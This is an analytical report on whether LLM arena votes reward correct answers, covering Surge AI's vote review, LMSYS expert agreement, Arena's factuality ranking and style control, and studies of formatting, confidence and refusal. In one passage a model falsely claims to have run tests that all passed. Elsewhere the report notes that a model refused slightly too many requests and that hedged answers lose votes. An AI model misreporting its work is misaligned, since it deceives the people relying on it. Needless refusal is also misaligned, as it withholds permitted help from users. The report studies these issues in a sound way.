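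This is plausible, but the comparison may exaggerate the difference. GPT-5.2 tagged the answers by comparing the two in each pair, which makes it more likely to assign a style to one and not the other. It did not compare the randomly paired answers with each other, because they were paired after tagging. A better comparison would be with pairs of right answers that voters called a tie.

### Surge AI's review of 500 votes

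Surge AI reviewed 500 votes and disagreed with 52% of them. It calls those votes wrong in a heading, but a reviewer can disagree with a voter about which of two birthday poems is better without either being mistaken.

The company does not explain how it chose the 500 votes, who reviewed them, what the reviewers were asked to judge or whether they knew which answer had won. It also does not say how it treated ties, so the 52% disagreement rate can be read in two ways. If everyone had to choose A or B, two people tossing coins would disagree 50% of the time, and 52% would mean that the votes and reviews agreed about as often as chance. If ties were allowed, two people choosing at random, but picking each option as often as voters did in the 2025 release, would disagree 66% of the time, and 52% would mean that the votes and reviews agreed more often than chance.

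Surge AI's examples are more informative about what can go wrong. In one, the winning answer claimed that Dorothy says a particular line in *The Wizard of Oz* when she first sees the Emerald City. She actually says it when she arrives in Oz, as the losing answer stated. A commenter in *LMArena is a cancer on AI*, a forum thread started by jumploops, pointed out that anyone could settle this by watching the first half hour of the film.

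In a later article, Surge AI describes a user who asked how to turn $1,200 into $12 billion in five years. An answer with a five-year plan, sample portfolios and a growth table beat one explaining that this would require a ten-million-fold return and was impossible. Examples like these prove that a badly wrong answer can win, but they don't show how often it happens, because a company could find a handful among millions of votes even if the error rate were low.

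The same article launches Antidote, a rival leaderboard on which Surge AI's own experts grade the answers, giving the company a further commercial interest in the matter. Its criticism may still be correct, but that interest is a good reason to want the method behind the 52%. Other researchers cannot check the figure without the 500 votes and the reviewers' reasons.

Its claim that voters spend two seconds on their choice does not fit the results from *RSI Arena*, the one arena that reports a check on reading time. In the first stage, 1,291 of 1,685 votes (77%) passed checks that included reading time. In the second stage, 1,319 of 1,444 (91%) passed. Many of those voters were at a research conference and may have been unusually patient. The public arena could attract less careful voters, although one commenter in jumploops's thread reports asking it only about niche subjects they know well.

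### What careful reviewers found in 2024

Chiang and colleagues at LMSYS ran a better documented review for their 2024 paper on the arena. They had Berkeley graduate students rejudge random battles between GPT-4-Turbo and a weaker model, either Llama-2-13B or GPT-3.5-Turbo. The students, who did not know which model had written which answer, spent three to five minutes on each pair and checked facts with a search engine.

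| Agreement between | GPT-4-Turbo and Llama-2-13B | GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-3.5-Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| Voters and first expert | 72.8% | 73.8% |
| Voters and second expert | 77.8% | 83.1% |
| The two experts | 89.8% | 79.4% |

LMSYS attributed most of the disagreement between experts to prompts with no single right answer. It estimated that voters agreed with experts 5 to 10 percentage points less often than experts agreed with each other, and attributed this gap mostly to voters making mistakes or overlooking factual errors. The gap was about 14 points in the pairing against Llama-2-13B, but averaged only about 1 point in the pairing against GPT-3.5-Turbo, where the second expert agreed with the voters more often than with the other expert.

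These agreement rates are hard to interpret because GPT-4-Turbo was usually the better model. Against Llama-2-13B, voters preferred it 81% of the time and the first expert preferred it 89% of the time. Two people who favoured it at those rates but chose their exceptions independently would agree on about 75% of pairs if neither called a tie. The voters and the first expert agreed on 72.8%. Ties would lower the expected figure somewhat, so the voters may have done better than this comparison suggests. But most of the agreement could still come from a shared preference for the stronger model, rather than from voters noticing errors in particular answers.

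The difference from Surge AI's result may partly reflect which models were compared. Careful reviewers should agree more easily when comparing GPT-4-Turbo with a much weaker model than when comparing two leading models from 2025. Even so, the Berkeley experts disagreed with each other 10% to 21% of the time, so no reviewer should expect to agree with every vote.

### Code

There is no known count of how often wrong code beats correct code in arena votes, although many arena prompts are about code. Such a count would need a test for every program, and arena users rarely supply one. A program can also work on the example the user tried and fail on the next input.

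Jung and colleagues found indirect evidence that correctness matters to voters on some technical prompts. Three Claude models ranked in the top five for data processing and analysis, although none ranked in the top 20 overall. When they asked a language model why the Claude answers had won, its explanation cited correctness and precision in handling structured data. The model had no access to the voters' reasons, so this explanation is a hypothesis about what they noticed.

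*SWE-IF* (2025) compares 31 models on whether their programs work and whether they follow instructions about other qualities of the code. A score combining the two measures predicted human preference substantially better than either did alone, which suggests that people value working code but also care about other things. Because the study compares models, it doesn't show how often broken programs win votes. This would be easier to count on an arena that runs the programs, and *BigCodeArena* (Zhuo, Jin and colleagues, 2025) presents running the code as a way to get more reliable preferences.

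### Facts

No comparable count has turned up for factual questions either. Arena has audited factual claims in its models' answers, but it checked claims individually and did not measure how often a wrong answer beats a correct one. The closest to direct evidence on users' choices is a small exercise in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* by Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026). They drew 50 random conversations from PRISM, a dataset of crowdworkers' chats with language models, and spent up to 30 minutes trying to verify each factual claim.

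Most of the conversations were about recommendations, emotions or opinions. Only 12 responses contained factual claims, and 9 of those had at least one error. With so few responses, the models' true error rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 43% to 95%. In two cases, the user picked the option with the most mistakes. We can't calculate an error rate for users from these two cases, because Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale don't report how often users could choose between a more accurate and a less accurate option.

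The errors they found were mostly plausible, such as slightly inexact numbers or invented book titles attributed to real authors. Some were false statistics that reputable sources had repeated. A user would have had to look these up to notice them, and a quick search might have confirmed the mistake. Two errors concerned health: one response understated the risk of dying from pregnancy in the United States, and another misattributed a recommendation on daily sugar intake.

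Users' prior beliefs made a large difference. One user, an expert on Italian comics, kept testing the model until it invented something. Another asked about the safety of COVID vaccines and dismissed the correct replies as propaganda, so more time to read would not have helped.

Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale separately analyzed what 1,500 PRISM participants wrote about how an AI should behave, and found that 49% asked for truthfulness, more than asked for any other quality. Two conversations are far too few to show how often people who want accurate answers choose inaccurate ones. Their answers are also harder to classify than those in the mathematics count, because an answer with one inexact number among ten correct claims is neither entirely right nor entirely wrong.

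## What fact-checking arena answers shows about preference and accuracy

An answer that mixes true and false claims can be judged by checking each claim, which Arena now does on a large scale. Its factuality ranking, which Arena's *Product Changelog* dates to 14 July 2026, combines votes with an automatic check of the claims in the answers. Visitors have to switch this ranking on, and the standard leaderboard does not use the check. Arena explains that checking claims by hand is slow, so votes may not reflect factual errors. Unlike style control, the ranking includes a direct check for factual errors.

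### From an answer to a factuality outcome

Arena first draws a random sample of battles, which are pairs of answers competing for a vote. It extracts atomic claims, or single statements, from each answer and keeps those that are objective, unambiguous and verifiable on the web. For example, it keeps a claim about the US president's age but not a claim that the president is doing a good job.

Search agents (AI systems that look things up online) then estimate how likely each claim is to be true. According to Arena's *How to see AI Rankings in Factuality Leaderboards* (2026), a claim counts as true if it agrees with credible sources on the internet, and several verifiers check each one. Arena calibrates the raw estimates using claims whose truth people have already established. For example, about 90% of the claims given a 90% probability should be true.

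Arena averages the probabilities within each answer and compares the two averages. If these are t_A and t_B, answer A's factuality outcome is

$$z = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(t_A - t_B)/\tau}}$$

An outcome of 1 is a full win for A, 0 is a full loss and 0.5 is a tie. The temperature τ controls how sharply the outcome moves toward a win as the gap in accuracy grows.

Suppose answer A makes five claims, four with a probability of 0.95 and one with 0.20, for an average of 0.80. Answer B makes three claims, each at 0.95. With an assumed temperature of 0.05, the gap of −0.15 gives z = 0.05, so A gets a twentieth of a win because of one doubtful claim.

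Arena sets the temperature so that factuality outcomes vary as much as votes do, which probably puts most of them close to 0 or 1. If votes count as 1, 0 or (for a tie) 0.5, and 27.5% are ties as in the 2025 release, their variance is about 0.18, which is more than outcomes close to 0.5 could have. If the gaps in accuracy follow a bell curve, one side would get at least 0.97 of a win in about half the battles. A single mistake by the checker could then reverse the outcome of a battle, although random mistakes would largely average out over many battles.

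### One rating from two signals

Arena fits one score per model to the votes and the factuality outcomes together. Let p be the Bradley-Terry probability that A's model beats B's, let y be the vote (1 if A won, 0 if B won) and let w be the factuality weight. The combined loss is

$$L = (1 - w)\,\overline{\ell(y, p)} + w\,\overline{\ell(z, p)} + \lambda \sum_m \xi_m^2$$

$$\text{where}\quad \ell(u, p) = -u \ln p - (1 - u)\ln(1 - p)$$

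The first bar stands for an average over all battles with votes, and the second for an average over the audited battles. This form follows Arena's verbal description. Averages are the natural reading because the millions of votes would far outweigh the audit in a plain sum. The last term is a small penalty that keeps the scores ξ from becoming extreme. The rating depends only on votes when w = 0 and only on factuality when w = 1.

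The default weight is 25%. Suppose the voter in the example preferred A, so y = 1 and z = 0.05, and every battle between these two models went the same way. Ignoring the small penalty, the loss is 0.69 if the models have equal scores, 0.55 if A's model has a 76% chance of winning, and 0.63 if it has a 90% chance. The fit settles at 76%, which is 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 0.05. A's model still scores about 200 points higher, despite losing nearly every factuality comparison, because it won every vote.

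Real contests are much closer, so the same weight has more influence. *رتبه بندی مدلهای هوش مصنوعی*, a summary of the August 2026 leaderboards by the Iranian news agency Mehr News, ranks Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 first for text with 1508 points and OpenAI's best model 18th with 1482. With a 26-point gap, the OpenAI model should win about 46% of votes between the two. If we counted only these two models, the OpenAI model would tie at the default weight by averaging 61% in factuality outcomes.

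Arena calls the 25% figure a balance between preference and accuracy, and visitors cannot change it. The figure is a judgement about how much accuracy should count, since no data could show that 25% is correct and 40% is not.

### Answers that make no claims

A refusal contains no false claims, and neither does a poem, so Arena needs a rule for answers with nothing to check.

| Which answers make checkable claims | Factuality outcome |
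|---|---|
| Both | Depends on the gap between their averages |
| One, and its claims are true on the whole | Tie |
| One, and its claims are false on the whole | Loss for the answer that made them |
| Neither | None; only the vote counts |

An answer without claims can therefore tie or win on factuality but never lose. Arena relies on the votes to stop models from exploiting this. If a model never made a checkable claim, and a tenth of its opponents' answers were false overall, it would average 0.55 on factuality and could tie overall with 48% of the votes. An evasive model would probably win far fewer votes than that, so the rule seems fairly harmless at the default weight. If factuality had a weight of 100%, avoiding checkable claims would be an excellent strategy.

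The rule for one-sided battles is also rather coarse. An answer that gets the main point wrong but includes four true background claims counts as true overall, and ties with an answer that declined to guess.

### What the audit found

| | Text Arena | Search Arena |
|---|---|---|
| Audited battles | about 130,000 | about 40,000 |
| Claims checked | over 1.3 million | over 700,000 |
| Battles with a claim in at least one answer | 76% | 88% |
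| Average claims per answer | 5 | nearly 10 |
| Claims judged true | 87% | 89% |

Claims in Search Arena, where models can search the web, are slightly more reliable than those in Text Arena. But Search Arena answers contain about twice as many claims, so they also contain more false ones, about 1 per answer compared with 0.65 in Text Arena. Arena automatically sends prompts that seem to need web access to Search Arena, which helps keep Text Arena's accuracy high.

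If 87% of individual claims are true and errors are independent, about half of all answers with five claims would contain at least one false claim. Errors probably cluster in particular answers, which would lower that share.

Arena reports that accuracy varies only slightly by subject. Models were most accurate on mathematical tasks, did reasonably well on software, medicine and science, and were least accurate on legal and government tasks.

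Across models, Arena finds a weak positive correlation between preference and factuality scores, and calls the two signals "largely orthogonal", meaning that one is a poor predictor of the other. One reason it suggests is that uninformative refusals contain no errors but lose votes. Another is that long answers full of facts can win votes for looking comprehensive while also introducing errors.

Most of the models that voters like best lose points as the factuality weight rises. OpenAI's GPT models and SpaceXAI's Grok models gain points or stay level, while Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini models lose points or stay level. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 and Baidu's Ernie 5.1 lose many points. Most open-source models also lose points, but Mistral Medium 3.5 and a preview of Tencent's Hunyuan Hy3 do not.

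A popular model can be more accurate than average and still lose points, because its advantage in accuracy is smaller than its advantage in votes. For example, a model that wins 64% of votes against average opponents leads them by 100 points. If its accuracy is exactly average, its lead shrinks to 74 points at the default weight. To gain points, it would have to win more than 64% of the factuality comparisons. Any two weakly related measures would produce this pattern among the leaders on one of them, so it isn't evidence that models become popular by being inaccurate. The weak positive correlation between votes and accuracy is slight evidence against that.

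Comparing factuality scores alone, Arena says OpenAI's newest models are generally more factual than Anthropic's. It also says OpenAI is the only developer whose flagship models have become steadily more factual as voters have come to like them more. Grok 4.1 was much less factual than the Grok 4 release before it, though later versions have recovered some of the loss. Google's most factual models are still the older Gemini 2.5 series. Preference scores rose over time for nearly every developer, so a developer that watched only the votes could have missed that its models weren't becoming more accurate.

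### Why the correlation cannot count wrong votes

We can't tell from these results how often the less accurate answer won a vote, because the correlation compares models' average scores, not the two answers in each vote.

If all models made errors at nearly the same rate, their factuality scores would differ mostly by chance and would barely correlate with voter preference, even if voters noticed most errors. Random mistakes by the checker would also weaken the correlation, regardless of how people voted. A strong correlation would be little evidence that voters notice errors, because, as with the mathematics votes, accurate answers may also be better written.

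Arena has both the vote and the accuracy of the two answers for each audited battle, so it could publish a count of how often voters chose the more accurate one. Its post doesn't include that count. Jung and colleagues made this comparison for mathematics, but their 74% success rate doesn't apply to claims about law or medicine.

*Chatbot Arena Meets Nuggets* (2025) analysed about 7,000 Search Arena battles and found a significant correlation between votes and nugget scores, which measure how many of the important points an answer covers. Voters may therefore respond to useful content even if they miss errors. But a high nugget score doesn't mean an answer is accurate, because it can cover every important point and still include several false ones.

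### What an average of claims leaves out

Arena's average gives every claim in an answer equal weight. Suppose someone asks how many planets the solar system has. One answer says nine and adds four true claims about them. Another says eight, adds three true claims and gets the date of Neptune's discovery wrong. Each answer has one false claim in five, so they tie on factuality, although only the second answers the question correctly.

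In *All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others*, Wanner, Azzopardi and colleagues (2025) measured how much this matters. They had a language model write long answers to 6,733 queries, then produce two altered versions of each. One version falsified the most important piece of information, for example by changing Geronimo's tribe from Apache to Sioux, and the other left it out.

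For queries with a single correct answer, an earlier scoring method that also averages claims gave the original answers 82.6%, the falsified versions 76.6%, and the versions without the key fact 82.8%. A reader who wanted that fact would have found both altered versions useless or worse.

These answers contained about 22 claims each, so a single false claim had little effect on the average score. Arena's text answers average five claims, so one error lowers the score much more. Arena's method should therefore detect decisive errors more often, but it still cannot distinguish them from trivial ones. When Wanner and colleagues counted only the claims a language model marked as vital, the score was 72.8% for the original answers and 48.7% for the falsified ones. Arena could try something similar, though its scores would then depend on which claims a model marks as vital.

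*Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (Amatya, Setty and colleagues, 2026) found that common claim-based scores also give credit for padding, meaning true statements that have nothing to do with the question. Removing irrelevant claims lowered the share of supported claims by 4 to 15 percentage points for models that answered at length. The paper did not test Arena's checker, but padding would raise Arena's averages too unless the checker filters out irrelevant claims.

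Averages can also penalize informative answers. Arena compares a hypothetical, very helpful answer that contains a lot of information, 90% of it true, with one that contains very little, all of it true. At the assumed temperature of 0.05, the helpful answer would get only 0.12 of a win. Arena acknowledges that its check is "very pedantic" and that most people would prefer the helpful answer unless the stakes were extremely high.

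### Mathematics, code and the limits of the web

Web sources can confirm what a programming library does by default or what a named theorem states, but usually not whether a program a model has just written works or whether the model added up a user's expenses correctly. Arena's finding that models are largely factual on mathematical tasks is therefore weak evidence that their final results are right. Jung and colleagues counted about a fifth of the answers to mathematics prompts as wrong. Those answers came from 2025 models, so the two findings aren't directly comparable, but both could be true of the same model if it stated the theorems correctly and then miscalculated.

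Arena's factuality measure also excludes false statements about the conversation itself. If a model says it ran tests and they all passed, but it ran none, Arena classes the claim as a hallucination and doesn't count it as a factual error. False claims of this kind may do programmers the most harm.

### How reliable is the checker?

Automatic checkers can disagree about the same claims. In *The Wisdom of the Loudest* (2026), an audit of Reddit's AI search tool, one checker flagged 28.8% of 2,000 claims as unsupported and another flagged 11.0%. Only 8.7% were flagged by both. But both checkers found the highest rate of unsupported claims in finance. If Arena's checker behaves similarly, its comparisons between models or subjects deserve more trust than its headline figure of 87%.

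*Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026) compared several language-model judges with a human annotator on 102 claims and found agreement of 80% to 90%. Two human annotators agreed with each other on 88% of a smaller set. One of the judges, GPT-5.2, rejected 12 claims that the annotator accepted, apparently because it was stricter about overstatement.

Human labels can be poor too, which matters because Arena uses labelled claims to calibrate its probabilities. *DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) tested PhD-level specialists on claims from long research reports whose truth was already known. Unassisted, the specialists judged only 60.8% correctly, but their accuracy reached 90.9% after four rounds of auditing labels. Claims in arena answers are probably easier to check, but the result shows that the quality of a reference set depends heavily on how people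 label it. The false statistics that Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale traced to reputable sources could mislead a search agent too.

A checker whose probabilities are right on average could still be too generous to one developer's models and too harsh on another's, and Arena's confidence intervals would not reveal this. Arena reported in September 2026 that language models acting as judges prefer their own answers 70% more often than people do, but it does not name the models behind its search agents. The bias may be smaller in fact-checking, because looking up a fact leaves less room for taste than choosing a favourite answer. Arena could measure it by having checkers from several developers judge the same claims.

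### Outside assessments

Arena designed and ran the audit and published the results on its own site. The company reports an annualised run rate of $100 million, and its main product is a leaderboard that critics say rewards wrong answers. A factuality ranking helps Arena answer those critics, but the audit also draws attention to a weakness in the votes the company depends on, so its results are not simply self-serving.

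No independent test of the ranking seems to exist. Mehr News describes the ranking without examining its method. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, which runs to 26 October 2026, lists no change to the method or the weight since the launch, but it doesn't list the launch either.

Another ranking of accuracy gives a different order. In March, Expansión's *ChatGPT, Claude o Gemini* (2026) reported results from Artificial Analysis, which benchmarks models. Its Omniscience Index rewards correct answers, penalises wrong ones and does not penalise a model for declining to answer. On a scale from −100 to 100, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 33, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 14 and GPT-5.4 scored 6. In Arena's audit, published four months later, OpenAI's newest models did better than Anthropic's.

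The two rankings do not cover all the same models, and they measure different things. A model can do well in Arena's audit by making few false claims in everyday conversations, but to score well on the Omniscience Index, it must also know the answers to the test questions.

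## Which features of presentation go with winning

Longer answers tend to win arena votes. In *RSI Arena*, the longer answer won 72% of decided votes. It won 57% when it was less than 1.2 times as long as the other answer, and 81% when it was more than 6.7 times as long. Longer answers may have won because they explained more, because better models write more, or because length looks like thoroughness to voters who don't check the answers. Researchers have tried to separate these explanations by adding features of presentation to the rating formula.

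### How style control works

Style control extends the Bradley-Terry formula with a term for each measured difference between the two answers. In log-odds, the formula becomes:

$$\ln \frac{P(A \text{ beats } B)}{1 - P(A \text{ beats } B)} = (\xi_A - \xi_B) + \sum_f \gamma_f z_f$$

Here z_f is the difference between the two answers in feature f, such as length or the number of bold passages, and γ_f is the weight of that feature. Arena divides each difference by the sum of the two values, so a 20-token gap becomes 0.02 between answers of 520 and 500 tokens but 0.33 between answers of 40 and 20 tokens. Arena then rescales the results so that one unit is one standard deviation.

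The fit estimates the scores and weights together, and can separate them because the same model writes more on some prompts than on others. If models win more often when their answers are unusually long compared with their opponents', length gets a positive weight.

Suppose model A wins 60% of its votes against model B and writes answers one standard deviation longer. The log-odds of a 60% win rate are 0.405. Arena's 2024 estimate of the length weight is 0.249, so length accounts for more than half of A's log-odds. The remaining 0.156 corresponds to a win rate of 54%, and A's lead shrinks from 70 rating points to 27. The *Arena-Hard* test set uses a similar adjustment, and *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (2024) describes the aim as estimating what people would prefer if every model had the same style.

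### Arena's first results

Style control followed a dispute about GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model released in July 2024 that ranked surprisingly high on the arena. Interconnects' *GPT-4o-mini changed ChatBotArena* examined the model's battles, particularly those against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and found that GPT-4o mini favoured lists and line breaks, while Claude refused slightly too many requests.

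LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (August 2024) introduced an adjustment for length and for the numbers of headers, lists and bold passages. An answer one standard deviation longer had 28% higher odds of winning, while each formatting feature added only 2% to 3%.

Adjusting for both length and formatting moved GPT-4o mini from 6th place to 11th and Grok-2 mini from 6th to 18th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th. GPT-4o mini also placed 11th when only formatting was controlled for, compared with 8th for length alone, partly because lists and headings are more common in long answers. When LMSYS left length out, the weight for lists rose from 0.031 to 0.111, because it then included some of the advantage of longer answers.

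In April 2025 Arena tried adding emoji and tone to the features its leaderboard adjusts for, using a language model to classify each answer's tone. *Sentiment Control* reports that very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time, and that neutral answers lost to every other tone except mildly negative. Even very negative answers beat neutral ones 54% of the time, which Arena attributes to prompts such as "Roast me". The added adjustment lowered the experimental Llama 4 Maverick, which Meta had customised for human preference, and raised Claude 3.7. The standard adjustment still covers length and formatting, and has been the leaderboard's default view since May 2025, according to *RSI Arena*.

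### What 137,293 French votes show

*What Wins a Vote?* (2026) is the fullest recent analysis. In it, Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent analysed 137,293 decided votes on French-language conversations from Compar:IA, an arena run by the French Ministry of Culture and the government's digital directorate. They measured only the text on the screen when the user voted, excluding anything added later in the 11% of conversations that continued. Zilinskas is affiliated with Compar:IA.

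The table shows how much higher the odds of winning were for an answer with one standard deviation more of each feature. All the estimates account for which model wrote the answer.

| Feature | Each formatting feature alone | All formatting features together | With length and language added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bold text | +27.0% | +19.0% | +11.0% |
| Headers | +22.3% | +9.1% | +6.8% |
| Lists | +16.8% | +6.6% | +1.7% (not significant) |
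| Emoji | +8.8% | +3.5% | +3.3% |
| Code blocks | +4.8% | +0.8% (not significant) | +2.4% |
| Length | – | – | +8.3% |
| Vocabulary variety | – | – | +16.8% |

If two models were otherwise even, 19% higher odds would mean winning about 54% of votes, or a lead of 30 rating points. With 11% higher odds, the lead would be 18 points. The last column covers only the 127,092 votes for which every measurement was available. On those votes, the estimate for bold text was 20.4% before the other features were added, so the added features reduced it to 11.0%, not the smaller sample. The French study's percentages are not directly comparable with LMSYS's because it standardised absolute differences between answers instead of relative ones.

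Vocabulary variety is the share of different words in a stretch of 50, averaged across the answer. A stretch with 40 different words scores 0.8. Short stretches keep the measure nearly independent of length, whereas the share of different words in a whole answer falls as the answer grows. The association with winning remained when Zilinskas and colleagues removed common function words (+11.7%) or, to roughly exclude names, capitalised words (+13.3%).

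It is unclear what voters are responding to when they favor answers with more varied vocabulary. Few people would notice a slightly higher share of different words, but voters might notice that an answer repeats itself less or gives more specific details. Vocabulary variety could therefore reflect an answer's content as much as its style.

Adding length and language moved 36 of the 116 models at least ten places from their raw ranking. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, which uses a lot of formatting, fell 48 places, and GPT-5.3 rose 43. Compar:IA's live leaderboard has a different adjustment, for length and formatting. In July 2026, switching it on moved GPT-5.3 from 47th place to 1st and Mistral Medium from 2nd to 28th.

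Many models have similar ratings, so such large moves are possible even though presentation predicts individual votes poorly. The fitted formula predicted 63.5% of votes correctly from formatting and the identity of the models. Adding length and language raised this only to 64.2%.

### Subjects, tasks and longer conversations

Bold text went with winning in all 14 subjects that Zilinskas and colleagues tested separately, though the estimates for three smaller subjects could be due to chance. It went with 64% higher odds of winning in politics and government, 44% in law, 36% in health and 15% in education, compared with 22% across all subjects under the same method. The stronger link in law and health may arise because answers in those fields often contain exceptions and warnings, which bold text helps readers find. It would be worrying if voters were instead relying on the bold text itself,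 because mistakes in those fields are serious and hard to spot.

The results by task are less certain because Zilinskas and colleagues sorted prompts with unvalidated keyword rules, and about a third of prompts fitted no category. Bold text went with 28% higher odds of winning on coding prompts. Code blocks went with 13% higher odds on coding prompts but 6% lower odds on writing prompts, which may be why they seemed to have little effect overall. Mathematics prompts had only 1,472 votes, and no formatting feature was clearly associated with winning on them.

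Bold text was also less strongly associated with winning when people voted after more than one exchange. In the model with all the features, it went with 15.8% higher odds of winning in single-exchange conversations and 3.1% higher odds in longer ones. The figure for vocabulary variety fell only slightly, from 16.2% to 13.7%. Zilinskas and colleagues suggest that bold text and headings may help most when voters have little else to judge by, since voters in longer conversations can also see how well a model follows instructions and responds to corrections.

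Making people talk to the models for longer might not make them pay less attention to formatting. Users decide whether to continue, and those who do may have harder problems, more patience or two first answers that they couldn't choose between. Any of these could explain the difference. The dataset has no user identifiers, so Zilinskas and colleagues could not compare the same person's votes in short and long conversations.

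### Confidence, hedging and refusal

Style control does not account for how confident an answer sounds. Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) measured this in *Feedback Forensics*, using 10,000 English-language arena conversations from the summer of 2024. They asked a language model which answer in each pair showed more of a trait, such as confidence, then compared its choices with the votes.

A measure called strength combines how often the two answers differ in a trait with how often the answer showing more of it wins. It runs from −1 to 1, where 0 means no relationship between the trait and winning. For example, if the answers differ in confidence in half of all pairs, and the more confident answer wins 60% of those, the strength is 0.10.

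| The answer ... | Strength |
|---|---|
| has more structured formatting | 0.17 |
| is more verbose | 0.16 |
| is more factually correct, in the language model's judgement | 0.11 |
| makes more confident statements | 0.10 |
| admits limitations or uncertainty more | −0.05 |
| refuses to answer | −0.05 |

Confident answers tended to win and answers that admitted uncertainty tended to lose, but both relationships were weaker than those for formatting and length. A weak overall relationship can still reflect a large penalty if the trait is rare. If answers differed in admitted uncertainty in only a tenth of pairs, a strength of −0.05 would mean that the more uncertain answer won 25% of those pairs. If they differed in half of pairs, it would have won 45%.

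The figure for confidence is somewhat uncertain. Two of the researchers labelled a sample of pairs and agreed on which answer was more confident only 67% of the time, compared with 89% for verbosity. Findeis and colleagues also measured each trait separately, and the language model often labelled the same answer as more confident, longer and more correct, so some of the apparent advantage of confidence could come from length or accuracy.

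The row on factual correctness doesn't measure whether voters chose correct answers, because the language model judged correctness without an answer key. In the sample, its choices matched the researchers' combined labels only 64% of the time. Confident wording and good layout could have influenced its judgments as well as the voters'.

In *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*, Pasch (2025) studied refusals and disclaimers in almost 50,000 arena battles. He trained a classifier that categorized answers correctly 88% of the time in tests.

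| Type of answer | Won | Lost | Tied |
|---|---|---|---|
| No refusal or disclaimer | 36% | 33% | 31% |
| Attempts the task but mentions its own limits | 30% | 39% | 31% |
| Attempts the task but raises an ethical concern | 38% | 34% | 28% |
| Declines because of its own limits | 16% | 46% | 39% |
| Declines for ethical reasons | 8% | 51% | 41% |

The second row is the closest to hedging. Such an answer might say that it can't predict a football team's line-up for certain and then suggest a likely one. These answers won 43% of their decided votes, compared with 52% for ordinary answers. Answers with an ethical caveat showed no such drop, so voters do not seem to dislike every kind of qualification. But Pasch's comparison doesn't hold the models constant, and the hedged answers may have won less often because weaker models produced more of them.

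Answers in which the model declined because of its own limits did much worse, winning about a quarter of decided votes. This could discourage a model from admitting that it doesn't know today's gold price, for example. Voters were right to penalise such a refusal if the other answer gave the correct price, but wrong if it invented one. Pasch's data do not distinguish between these cases.

In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026), an experiment outside the arenas, participants were more satisfied with hallucinated answers than with refusals, though they liked genuine answers best. An explanation made occasional refusals less unpopular.

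No published study of arena votes seems to have measured the effect of confident wording or hedging while controlling for length, formatting and the model that wrote the answer. Liu (2026) included a hedging score in an analysis of Arena's 2025 release but did not report a result for it. His flattery score did not predict the winner.

### Bias or a sign of quality?

Comparing models of similar strength helps test whether style goes with winning only because stronger models write in a certain style. Liu used 11 features, such as word count, headings and tone, to predict about 98,000 decided votes. Given a random winning case and a random losing one, his formula ranked the winning case higher 65.6% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. When the two competing models had nearly equal overall win rates, the formula's score fell to 58.5%, while predictions based on which models were competing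 scored 53%. Liu concludes that the top of the leaderboard "has become a beauty pageant".

That conclusion is too strong, because two models with the same overall win rate can still give answers of very different quality to a particular prompt, and the better answer may well be longer or more clearly organised. In the close contests, the weight of word count fell by 76%, which suggests that much of the advantage of longer answers in the full dataset came from stronger models writing more.

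Experts also tend to prefer longer answers. In MultiPref, a dataset in which experts and non-experts judged the same pairs, Findeis and colleagues found that verbosity had a strength of 0.30 to 0.32 among experts and 0.37 among non-experts. The small gap suggests that length doesn't appeal only to people who can't judge the content. The experts may have shared some of the non-experts' bias, but they may also have found more of what they were looking for in longer answers.

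Comparisons with external benchmarks provide the best evidence against treating style's effect on votes as error. If style mainly hides differences in ability, adjusting for it should bring an arena ranking closer to rankings from tests with known answers. Zilinskas and colleagues checked this against seven benchmarks. The Epoch Capabilities Index, a broad measure that covered 38 of their models, had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the raw arena ranking, 0.70 after adjusting for formatting and 0.64 after the full adjustment. For GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, the correlations were 0.75, 0.74 and 0.66.

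Adjusting for formatting lowered the correlation between ratings and all seven benchmarks, but every difference was small enough to be due to chance. The benchmarks also covered many of the same models, so they are not seven independent tests. GPT-5.3 and Mistral Medium, which moved furthest on the live leaderboard, were missing from the Epoch comparison. *RSI Arena* also found that style control did not improve the correlation between ratings and benchmark progress, which was 0.73 before and 0.72 after for the ten models trained for its experiment.

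These results put the burden of proof on anyone who claims that an adjusted ranking measures ability more accurately. They do not show that the raw rankings are better, because a benchmark may miss qualities that matter to arena users. LMSYS itself warned in 2024 that length and quality could go together, for example when a model explains its reasoning on a hard question. Zilinskas and colleagues recommend publishing both rankings, so that readers can see how much a model's position depends on the adjustment.

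### Why style control cannot detect wrong answers

Two arenas could have the same votes and answer lengths for different reasons. Suppose that in both, every pair has one correct and one incorrect answer, and the longer answer wins 56% of votes. In the first, voters always identify the correct answer, which is the longer one 56% of the time. In the second, length is unrelated to correctness, and voters lean toward longer answers without checking whether they are correct. Style control ignores correctness, so it would make the same adjustment in both arenas. In the first, this would remove an advantage that a model had earned by being correct.

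Style control also has no effect when two answers have the same length and formatting. If a wrong answer wins such a comparison because it cites a convincing but invented source, the model that wrote it still gets full credit for the win.

To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to know both the style and the correctness of each answer. The 2025 mathematics data contain about 493 mixed pairs with graded answers, too few to detect small effects. The margin of error for one feature would be about 0.18 on the log-odds scale. The association between bold text and winning in the French votes was about that large before Zilinskas and colleagues controlled for length and language.

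## Controlled tests in which the experimenter knows the right answer

In these tests, researchers write or check both answers before anyone votes, so they know which one is right. They can also change an answer's length or tone and see whether people judge it differently, which arena data don't allow. The main experiments date from 2023 and 2024 and used models such as GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 1.3. Those models' error rates matter little now, but the way people judge answers has probably changed much less than the models have.

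### Planted errors and longer answers

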